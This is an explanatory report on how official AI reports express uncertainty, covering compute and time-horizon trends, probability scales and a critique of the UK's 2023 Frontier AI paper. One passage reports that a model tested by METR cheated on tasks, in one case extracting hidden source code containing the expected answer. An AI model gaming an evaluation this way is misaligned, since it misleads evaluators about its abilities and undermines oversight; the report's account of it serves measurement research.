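# How government and intergovernmental reports convey uncertainty about AI trends

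## Which AI trends do governments extrapolate, and where does the uncertainty come from?

Many government and intergovernmental reports on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on extrapolation, which means extending a measured trend beyond the data on the assumption that whatever produced it will continue. The reports repeatedly extrapolate trends in three measures. Training compute is the number of computing operations used to train an AI model. Benchmark scores measure how well models do on a fixed set of test tasks. The time horizon, a newer measure, is the length of the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is how long the tasks take skilled humans.

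Officials mostly take these figures from research organisations. The figures often come with error bars, which are numerical ranges around an estimate, such as a 95% confidence interval. For AI trends, error bars cover a fairly small part of the uncertainty, and readers need to know what the rest consists of to judge whether an official report was candid.

### What each trend measures

Training compute is the most physical of the three. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or word fragment) of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI, a research institute, compiles the best-known public estimates. When a developer doesn't publish its numbers, an outside analyst can estimate compute by multiplying the number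 of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the length of the training run, though some of those inputs may be guesses.

Projecting the compute curve forward assumes that companies will keep finding the money, chips and electricity for ever larger training runs. Using the curve to forecast what AI will be able to do also assumes that ability follows compute, and the events of 2025 cast doubt on that. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, which introduced an update to the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl described large gains in mathematics and science that came "largely without the need for larger training runs". Yoshua Bengio chairs the expert series. Developers had found a way to get more out of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, so anyone tracking only the size of training runs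 would have had little warning of the gains.

Benchmark scores come from developers, from the people who write the tests and from outside institutes that rerun them. Bengio and his co-authors reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25% within 2025. To extend that trend, a forecaster must assume that the next twenty points will be about as hard to gain as the last twenty, and must also decide what happens as scores near the maximum of 100%. Forecasters also can't join one benchmark's trend to the next. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how models learn to ace a test soon after it appears, and somebody then writes a harder one whose scores are not comparable with the old ones.

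The time horizon is meant to avoid that cycle by measuring easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time a person needs to complete them. Projections based on it assume that horizons will keep growing exponentially and that the time a task takes a person is a fair proxy for how hard it is for a machine.

### How METR turns task times into a trend line

The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they attempted tasks. They defined the length of each task as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. They had human times for 148 tasks and estimated the lengths of another 21 themselves. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person three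 seconds, writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading simulation with custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours.

Then AI models attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and the researchers marked every attempt as a pass or a fail. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and for each model METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to that decline:

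P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task. The fit estimates two parameters for each model. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the model's time horizon, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon, h, against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the time the horizon takes to double. For models released between 2019 and early 2025, they found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. To calculate the interval, they drew a new random selection of task families, tasks and attempts 10,000 times and refitted everything each time. A selection of easier tasks raises every model's horizon together, which moves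 the line up without changing its slope much, so the researchers trust the slope more than the horizon of any one model.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, explains that a two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can work alone, and that models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

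The choice of a 50% success rate matters a great deal. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter, although they doubled at nearly the same rate (every 204 days). The gap has since widened for at least one leading model. In a March note on its own modelling choices, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, and figures in the same note imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes on the same tests. Some work needs success rates far above 80%, for which METR has no estimate. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length, while the whole suite has 228.

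### Measurement error

A projection from such a line can be wrong for five reasons, and METR's intervals account for only part of one of them, measurement error.

The uncertainty they do cover is already large. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave a headline figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about twelve times the bottom, and Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the headline figure literally.

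The intervals leave out error in the human times, which METR's fit treats as exact. METR estimated in March that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' own guesses fall within a factor of four. The times for the longest tasks are likely to be overestimates, since extreme values in noisy data usually are. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of leading models by roughly 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either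 direction.

Mistakes in the analysis also add uncertainty. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected one in its curve fitting. The software had penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. The correction is small compared with a twelvefold interval, but the error had inflated the newest points most, which made the trend line steeper. The doubling times METR published before March are therefore probably a little too short.

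### The fitting window

A trend line also depends on where the analyst starts it. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger suite of tasks and doubling times for three different starting points. The table uses each doubling time to project a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 two years forward.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | 95% interval | Horizon in February 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
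| Released since 2019 | 196 days | none given | about 160 hours |
| Released since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | about 570 hours |
| Released since 2024 | 89 days | none given | about 3,500 hours |

Over two years (730 days), a starting task length of 12 hours doubles 3.7 times at the long window's rate of one doubling every 196 days, and 8.2 times at the short window's rate of one every 89 days. The long window therefore gives about 13-fold growth, to tasks of about one month at METR's figure of 167 working hours per month, while the short window gives nearly 300-fold growth, to tasks of about 21 months. This is an illustration, not a forecast. All three rates come from the January table, before the March correction, and the 196-day figure uses estimates from the older task suite for the three oldest models.

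On the older suite, where the doubling time since 2019 was also 196 days, METR gave an interval of 162 to 223 days. The same calculation with those two numbers gives a range of about 116 to 273 hours. A report could quote METR's interval accurately and still leave out most of the disagreement, because the interval is calculated from a fixed starting year.

The long window has more data and smooths over lucky years, but the short one is better if something really did change around 2024. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, sat well above the long-run line. Cotra faced this choice of window in January 2026, when she forecast the best horizon at the end of the year. The long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because she was unsure whether the faster rate was real, she raised her central guess to 24 hours and gave a range of 15 to 40 hours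 for her 20th to 80th percentiles.

Some of the apparent acceleration in the short window may also arise because difficulty does not rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold jumps. METR's January table lists a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. Leading models thus crossed the easier range during the years that the shorter windows cover.

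### Whether the causes will last

Even a perfectly measured trend with an agreed starting date can end. Exponential growth in anything physical eventually slows, but the early part of a curve that will flatten looks the same as the early part of one that won't. METR has explained that it does not fit a flattening curve to its data for this reason. No slowdown is visible yet, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. The exponential is a reasonable description of past growth but provides no evidence about when that growth will stop.

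The trend could also speed up. The January note by the METR author cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which one parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. There is little data to estimate this parameter, and changing it from one plausible value to another can move the arrival of the first AI that can fully take over coding from 2028 to 2050.

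Some evidence about the causes of AI progress challenges projections based on compute. In November 2026 METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to Anthropic's researchers using AI in their work. If that is correct, a forecaster who extends the recent rate assumes that AI will keep speeding up AI research, and one who returns to the older rate assumes that this help will fade. Both assumptions are defensible, but an official report that gives either projection without stating its assumption leaves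 out what the projection depends on.

### Whether the measure stands for real work

METR's tasks are mostly software tasks that are self-contained and automatically scored. When METR applied its method to tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. Even for software tasks, the horizon depends on whose time is measured. Kwa and colleagues gave real repairs from METR's own codebase to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. AI performance was in line with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would suggest. An eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to a day's work by a newcomer than by someone who knows the project.

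A projection's error depends on whether this gap stays constant. If horizons on real work are always a tenth of those on METR's tasks, they will reach each projected level 3.3 doublings late. That is about 21 months at 196 days per doubling, or ten months at 89. If the gap is widening, the projected growth rate is also wrong, and adding a fixed delay won't correct it.

The evidence conflicts on whether the gap is constant or widening. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for "messiness" (for instance, whether the situation changes during the task or resources are limited) and found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate, which favours a constant gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap is widening, using data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. He writes that OpenAI's internal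 horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. His data come from actual research work, which is an advantage over any test suite, but they cover only five months, and the objection to METR's fit since 2024 applies more strongly to his. Naam also notes that he used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable detail.

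METR has since partly addressed its critics' concerns. Its November 2026 update includes tasks that call for judgement, one of which required models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### The ceiling of the test

To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it has been running out of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January suite take eight hours or more, and METR had timed a human on just five of those. The Decoder reported that only five tasks in total take 16 hours or more. The fitted success rate for a strong model also falls slowly as tasks get longer. METR's March figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply that doubling a task's length from 12 to 24 hours lowers the chance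 of success only from 50% to about 40%, which across five tasks is an expected difference of half a success.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a result of "at least 16 hours" and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A writer who shortens the result to "16 hours" turns a lower bound into an estimate.

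A month later, METR (2026) could not get a robust measurement when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent set-up. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, and left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. Because that judgement relies partly on the trend, using the result as a new point on the trend would be somewhat circular.

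Ordinary benchmarks approach their maximum scores faster. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, Bengio and colleagues put the leading models at about 75% in December 2024 and at 85% within the following year. As scores approach 100%, a benchmark becomes less useful for measuring further progress. If all the questions were equally hard and none could be guessed, the information each one gives about a model's ability would be proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of answering it correctly. This value is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.13 at 85% and 0.02 at 98%. A slightly better model and a vastly better one would both score close to 100%, so a chart of the results would show progress levelling off whether or not it had.

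The remedy is a harder test, but changing the test changes the measured trend. METR's January revision lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, chiefly because the mix of tasks had changed. Even so, within weeks METR's February progress report (METR, 2026) described the new suite as "nearly saturated". The November update added much longer tasks, and the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

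## How can a report express uncertainty, and how do readers understand it?

If METR's long-run trend continues, AI models will reach a time horizon of about a month by early 2028. An official who puts that projection into a report can hedge it with a range, a probability word, a condition or a note of dissent. Each hedge covers only some of the reasons the projection might fail. Experiments show that readers often interpret a hedge differently from how its writer intended.

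### What each hedge conveys and omits

A numerical range shows how large the error could be, and anyone can later check whether the actual figure fell within it. But the range's reliability depends on the method used to calculate it. METR's interval, for example, doesn't account for uncertainty about which starting year to use.

A single probability word can account for several sources of uncertainty. An analyst who says AI will "likely" be able to complete month-long tasks by 2028 may already have allowed for a slowdown, a faulty measure and other problems, but readers can't see that reasoning. Unless the report uses calibrated language, which means defining its probability words in advance, readers also can't tell whether "likely" means 55% or 85%. "Could" and "may" are even less informative, because they apply to anything that is possible.

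A confidence rating describes the strength of the evidence behind an estimate, which is separate from how likely the outcome is. For example, anyone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who gives a new training method a 50% chance of working after reading one blog post about it should report low confidence in that estimate. A low rating means that the estimate may change, but doesn't show how far or in which direction, and it is of little use without a reason. The National Intelligence University, a US government college, lists the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes among those that contained unexplained confidence statements. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require reviews of how well intelligence reports express uncertainty.

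A conditional statement ("if the trend continues, models will complete month-long tasks by 2028") discloses the main assumption but not the chance that it holds. That chance can matter more than anything else in the sentence:

P(tasks) = P(tasks | trend continues) × P(trend continues) + P(tasks | trend breaks) × P(trend breaks)

Readers can agree with a conditional forecast and still disagree about how likely the outcome is. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of managing month-long tasks if the current trend continues and a 10% chance if it breaks. A reader who gives the trend an 80% chance of continuing should put the overall chance at 74%, and one who gives it 30% should put it at 34%. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives "if X were to occur then Y might happen" as an example of wording that implies a judgement without making it clear. One remedy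 is to judge the certainty of the cause and of the effect separately. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) asked for this in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, written for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments.

Scenarios are coherent accounts of possible futures. They can show how several developments might combine, which a range around a single number can't do. Scenarios usually don't come with probabilities, a practice that has both defenders and critics. Without probabilities, readers can't tell a central expectation from a remote possibility.

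Finally, a report can attribute disagreement by saying which experts expect growth to continue and which expect it to stall. This preserves a range of views that a consensus statement would hide, but it leaves out how many people hold each view and how good their evidence is. US intelligence analysts must tell readers about significant differences in judgement, for instance between two agencies. At the IPCC, Mastrandrea and colleagues warned that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggested that each author write down an individual assessment before discussion starts. Otherwise, a panel may publish a narrower range of views than its members held before they met.

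### Three official scales

The UK's probability yardstick, the US intelligence scale and the IPCC's likelihood scale each use seven defined terms for ranges of probability. The UK government traces the yardstick to Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, in the early 2000s. The US scale comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published in 2015.

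| UK probability yardstick | US ICD 203 | IPCC likelihood scale |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance: 0–5% | Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Realistic possibility: 40–50% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
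| Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–100% | Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The same word can therefore mean different things in different reports. A 60% chance is "likely" to a British or American intelligence analyst but "about as likely as not" to an IPCC author. "Very likely" starts at 80% for American analysts and at 90% for the IPCC.

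The scales also differ at the edges of their bands. ICD 203's bands meet, while the IPCC's overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". The yardstick leaves six gaps of about five percentage points each, or 30% of the scale in total. In the 2025 version, most of the boundaries are approximate, and the lowest and highest bands exclude 0% and 100%. "Realistic possibility" stops just short of 50%, so an analyst who thinks an event is exactly as likely as not has to choose a term for a lower or higher probability.

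Reports use separate scales for confidence and likelihood. IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. From these ratings they derive one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". Mastrandrea and colleagues warned against reading these levels as probabilities. The UK rates confidence as high, moderate or low. To stop readers confusing confidence with likelihood, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

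IPCC reports usually give either a likelihood or a level of confidence for a finding. A likelihood given alone implies high or very high confidence, so "likely" in an IPCC report also indicates that the evidence is strong. A UK analyst, by contrast, can call something likely while having low confidence in that judgement.

### How readers misread probability words

Defining a probability word helps only readers who know the definition and apply it. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested this with 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, who read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they used a slider to show the probability they thought the authors had in mind, then the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the sentences,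 and a second could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third group saw the IPCC's percentage range printed beside each probability word, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

Without printed percentages, 53% of the volunteers' best estimates fell outside the IPCC's ranges, and these estimates tended to be too close to the middle of the scale. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". With the percentages printed, the share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges fell to 41%, and the median for "very unlikely" fell to 17%, still above the IPCC's ceiling of 10%. The table of definitions helped much less. Across the four main terms, 13.5% of the ranges given by people who could open the table were entirely within the IPCC's ranges, compared with 6.1% for people who couldn't.

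The test itself may have caused some of the trouble with the negative terms. To get enough sentences containing "unlikely", the researchers rewrote several and created double negatives, such as "unlikely that there has not been" significant warming. However, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found the same pull towards 50% in 25 samples across 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Fordham University, where Budescu held a chair, more than 11,000 people took part, and the vast majority read "very likely" as around 70%. Adding numbers to the words doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

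*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) ran a similar test on ICD 203, whose bands, unlike the IPCC's, do not overlap. The test used eight statements from US intelligence reports and 924 members of the public, and measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. For example, someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the standard has 5–20%, shares 10 points with it out of the 19 that the two ranges span together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% for people who saw only the words and 66% for people who saw percentages in brackets after them. Neither a link to the full table nor a pop-up box made much difference. In an earlier online survey by Budescu's team, participants clicked on such a link only one time in eight.

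An overlap of 66% is low when the answer is printed next to the question. Budescu's team had also found imperfect agreement with bracketed numbers, and suggested that readers' existing beliefs partly drive their answers. Still, bracketed numbers work better than a scale printed once as a separate figure, which is the format used in the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* records unanimous criticism in this literature of probability words used alone. If readers of AI reports behave like readers of climate reports, they will underestimate the likelihood of developments described as nearly certain and overestimate the likelihood of those described as remote.

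### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Many scientists and communicators fear that admitting uncertainty makes them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first experiment, one group read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. A second group also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third was also told that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other groups read similar texts about tigers in India or global temperature.

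How the uncertainty was expressed mattered a great deal. In the four experiments combined, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and hardly affected trust in its source. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. On the BBC site, a range around the unemployment rate (3.7% to 4.1%) made readers see the figure as slightly less certain, with no detectable loss of trust. Readers judged a number preceded by "estimated" or "around" to be no more uncertain than the number alone.

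In the second experiment, some people saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide, but the width made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought the number was. They had no context to tell them whether a range was wide or narrow. A report that gives a twelvefold interval for an AI model's time horizon should therefore probably say that this is a wide interval.

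These findings concern facts about the present, and people might react differently to a forecast. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested this during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the first study, of 10,519 people in 12 countries, adding a range to the share of older patients needing hospital care (17%, with a range of 10% to 34%) lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. A vague sentence about uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. In the second study, 2,309 people in the UK read either the average daily deaths for the past week or a projection for the coming week (591 a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081). People considered the projection less certain than the current figure but trusted it no less, and adding the range did not measurably reduce trust. The vague sentence again reduced trust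 in the number.

Kerr and colleagues cite a less reassuring study, in which a range around projected COVID deaths lowered people's general trust in scientists. In earlier work summarised in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Kerr and colleagues never found that stating uncertainty increased trust. Officials should therefore not expect a range to make people trust them more, but any loss of trust is likely to be small.

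AI projections differ from these examples in ways that could matter. They look years ahead instead of a week, and their ranges can be wider than the roughly threefold range for COVID deaths. The comparison between forms probably applies to AI projections more reliably than the exact effects do. A sentence such as "there is considerable uncertainty about future progress" reduces trust and tells readers almost nothing, so report writers who have a range do better to print it.

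### The UK's instructions to its analysts

UK intelligence analysts have to state both how likely something is, using the yardstick, and how sound the basis for that judgement is. They rate their confidence with an evaluation tool that covers the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. A short statement with the rating identifies the remaining uncertainty, explains its effect and, where appropriate, describes what would raise confidence. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, named after the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, add that analysts should define any probability wording from outside the yardstick, separate judgements that rely on information from those that rely only on assumptions, and understand what follows if an assumption proves wrong.

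The American rules cover the future in more detail. ODNI wants analysts to assess plausible alternatives, particularly when forecasting trends, and to name indicators that would change their judgement. Analysts must also explain how a major judgement differs from earlier published ones.

If an analyst following both sets of rules wrote that models will manage month-long tasks by 2028 "if current trends continue", the analyst would also have to give a likelihood for the outcome itself and, in a separate sentence, a confidence rating. That rating could hardly be high for a subject this volatile. The analyst would also have to state that continued growth is an assumption and name a result that would count against it, such as a year in which horizons failed to double. This would take perhaps four sentences. However, these are rules for intelligence assessments, which many government reports on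 AI are not.

### The dispute over precision

The UK government prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more exact than it is. Jeffrey Friedman, Richard Zeckhauser and Philip Tetlock, who study judgement and forecasting, concluded that numbers are better. They found that rounding numerical forecasts into the coarse categories of verbal scales made them less accurate, which means the finer distinctions contained information.

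The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, shows where the loss comes from. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the true chance is p and the reader comes away with q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the error added by conveying the wrong number. If an analyst correctly puts a probability at 75% and readers take "likely" to mean the middle of its band, 65%, the added error is 0.01. If the analyst correctly puts it at 95% and readers take the analyst's phrase to mean 70%, as many did in the climate experiments, the added error is 0.0625, about six times as much. Misreading can therefore add more error than rounding, and printing the number reduces both.

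The Brier score understates the harm done by rounding low probabilities. "Remote chance" covers both 0.1% and 4%, but the expected damage from a disaster of a given size is forty times as great at 4%. A minister deciding how much to spend on prevention would want to know which figure the analyst meant.

People who worry about false precision can accept numerical probabilities on questions where forecasters have a track record and still object to them on a question like whether AI systems will take over AI research. Researchers can score forecasts only once the outcome is known, and many of the questions they have scored have a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, while AI systems taking over AI research has none. An analyst who puts the chance at 35% may have no good reason to prefer that to 20% or 50%, and others may quote the figure without its caveats. The finding that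 readers pay little attention to the width of a range supports this worry.

A word defined as a probability range is as precise as the range itself. Under the yardstick, "unlikely" means 25% to 35%. The yardstick has no word for the wider range needed by an analyst who can't choose between 20% and 50%. "Somewhere between 20% and 50%, with low confidence" is less exact than any term on the scale, but it describes the analyst's view more accurately. Numbers also make it possible to learn from mistakes. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of 15 to 40 hours for the year's best time horizon was specific enough for anyone to check, whereas a forecast of "considerably longer tasks" would not have been.

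Budescu and colleagues proposed that a statement should be as precise as the evidence behind it, and Mastrandrea and colleagues applied much the same idea in graded guidance for IPCC authors. If the processes behind a quantity are poorly known, authors describe only the evidence and the degree of agreement. If they know the direction of change or the order of magnitude, they add a level of confidence where they can. If they can defend a range, they give it, with a probability where possible. If they have a full probability distribution, they give that. They may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

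A report could give METR's doubling times as a range and state the starting year. The case for numbers is strong for measured trends like this one, because new results soon show how accurate the forecasts were. A report should probably not give a probability for when AI might automate AI research, because false precision is a greater concern there. But without one, ministers who have to act will rely on their own guess instead of the experts'.

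## How did the UK's 2023 discussion paper qualify its account of AI scaling?

In October 2023, British officials published a set of papers for the AI Safety Summit, which opened at Bletchley Park a week later. The main document, the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), is a discussion paper on the abilities and risks of the most advanced general-purpose models. It uses words such as "likely" without defining them, whereas Annex B, a security assessment that looks ahead to 2025, ties the same words to percentages. Annex A, by the Government Office for Science, looks further ahead and includes scenarios.

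The main paper attributes AI progress largely to scaling, which means training models with more compute and data. It gives a growth rate for each input, and its footnotes cite studies that report how uncertain those rates are.

### The reviewers and the disclaimer

Eight outside experts commented on a draft of the UK government's *Frontier AI*, and some of them held opposed views about AI. Yoshua Bengio had warned of catastrophic harm if people lose control of AI, a warning the paper cites in a footnote, and Paul Christiano works on the same danger. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is known for criticising inflated claims about AI. Sara Hooker's work informs the paper's account of bias in existing systems. The other four were William Isaac, Irene Solaiman, Alexander Babuta and John McDermid. Under the acknowledgements, *Frontier AI* states that it represents neither government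 policy nor the views of the panel, "who only provided comments for consideration".

A panel this divided can catch one-sided wording, and phrases such as "although this is contested" are common in the paper. But the drafters did not attribute comments to reviewers or record which objections they rejected, so readers cannot tell whether the critics who saw the text accepted it. The paper's web page advertises several reviewers as "leading minds", so their names add authority to claims they did not formally endorse.

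The disclaimer also doesn't help readers judge the growth figures, since it covers who is responsible for them and not how inaccurate they might be. A warning in the introduction is more useful. The drafters admitted there that they had concentrated on evidence for risks, and that some experts consider some of those risks overstated, so readers can allow for the bias in selection.

### The growth figures and the studies behind them

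The table compares four figures in the main paper with intervals from the research it cites, converted to the same units.

| Figure in the main paper | Qualification | Interval from the research |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute grew by a factor of 55 million in a decade | None | 0.7 million to 17 million over ten years |
| Better algorithms roughly halved compute needs each year | "Research suggests", "roughly" | Halved every 4 to 25 months |
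| Training data grew by over 50% a year | "Over" | 49% to 110% a year for text, 18% to 31% for images |
| One training run would cost $150 billion after seven more years | "If that trend continues" | $19 billion to $420 billion |

The compute figure has the least qualification and the clearest mistake. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected data on 123 notable AI systems and fitted exponential trends to their training compute. From 2010 to early 2022, compute doubled every 5.6 months, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 6.2. To calculate the interval, they resampled their data, as METR later did, and multiplied each system's compute by a random factor between a half and two to allow for errors in the estimates.

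Heim (2023), summarising the study, wrote that compute grew 55-million-fold in 12 years, which matches one doubling every 5.6 months. The main paper gives the same factor for "the past decade". Ten years at that rate gives a factor of about 2.8 million, so the main paper overstates the growth about twentyfold. Anyone who had worked out a range would probably have noticed the error, because even the fastest rate in the interval gives only 17 million in ten years.

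The 55 million figure also covers systems large and small, while the government's paper is about the largest. Sevilla and colleagues looked separately at 16 very large systems released since late 2015 and found a doubling time of 9.9 months, with an interval of 7.7 to 17.1, or growth of about 2.3 times a year instead of 4.4. They weren't confident that the two groups were distinct, and thought the slower rate might be noise. They also listed earlier studies with doubling times from 3.4 months to over two years, and warned readers against strong conclusions. The main paper included none of this. Adding two systems can be enough to change such a trend. In a later analysis by Epoch AI, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, the best fit changed to one with a sudden slowdown in 2018 when the game-playing programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were added.

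The discussion paper supports its claim about algorithms with two published studies, both on image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 system halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated a halving time of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. For language models, the discussion paper's main subject, the footnote cites only a "forthcoming analysis" with similar results.

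A halving time of one year is a sensible round figure between nine and 16 months. Over five years, it cuts the compute needed for a given result 32-fold. At the slow end of Erdil and Besiroglu's interval the cut is about fivefold, and at the fast end about 33,000-fold. The word "roughly" does not convey so wide a range. Erdil and Besiroglu also found that Hernandez and Brown's estimate could vary about tenfold depending on the level of performance chosen as the target. If the target is easy, early systems can reach it with a little more compute, so newer algorithms seem to save little. If it is hard, early systems may be unable to reach it on any realistic budget, so nearly all the improvement is attributed to newer algorithms.

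The figure of "over 50%" a year for data growth is cautious for text. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) found in *Will we run out of data?* that text datasets doubled every 15.8 months, or about 69% a year, and "over 50%" is near the bottom of their interval. But the drafters did not mention that the figure was for text alone. Image datasets grew about a third as fast.

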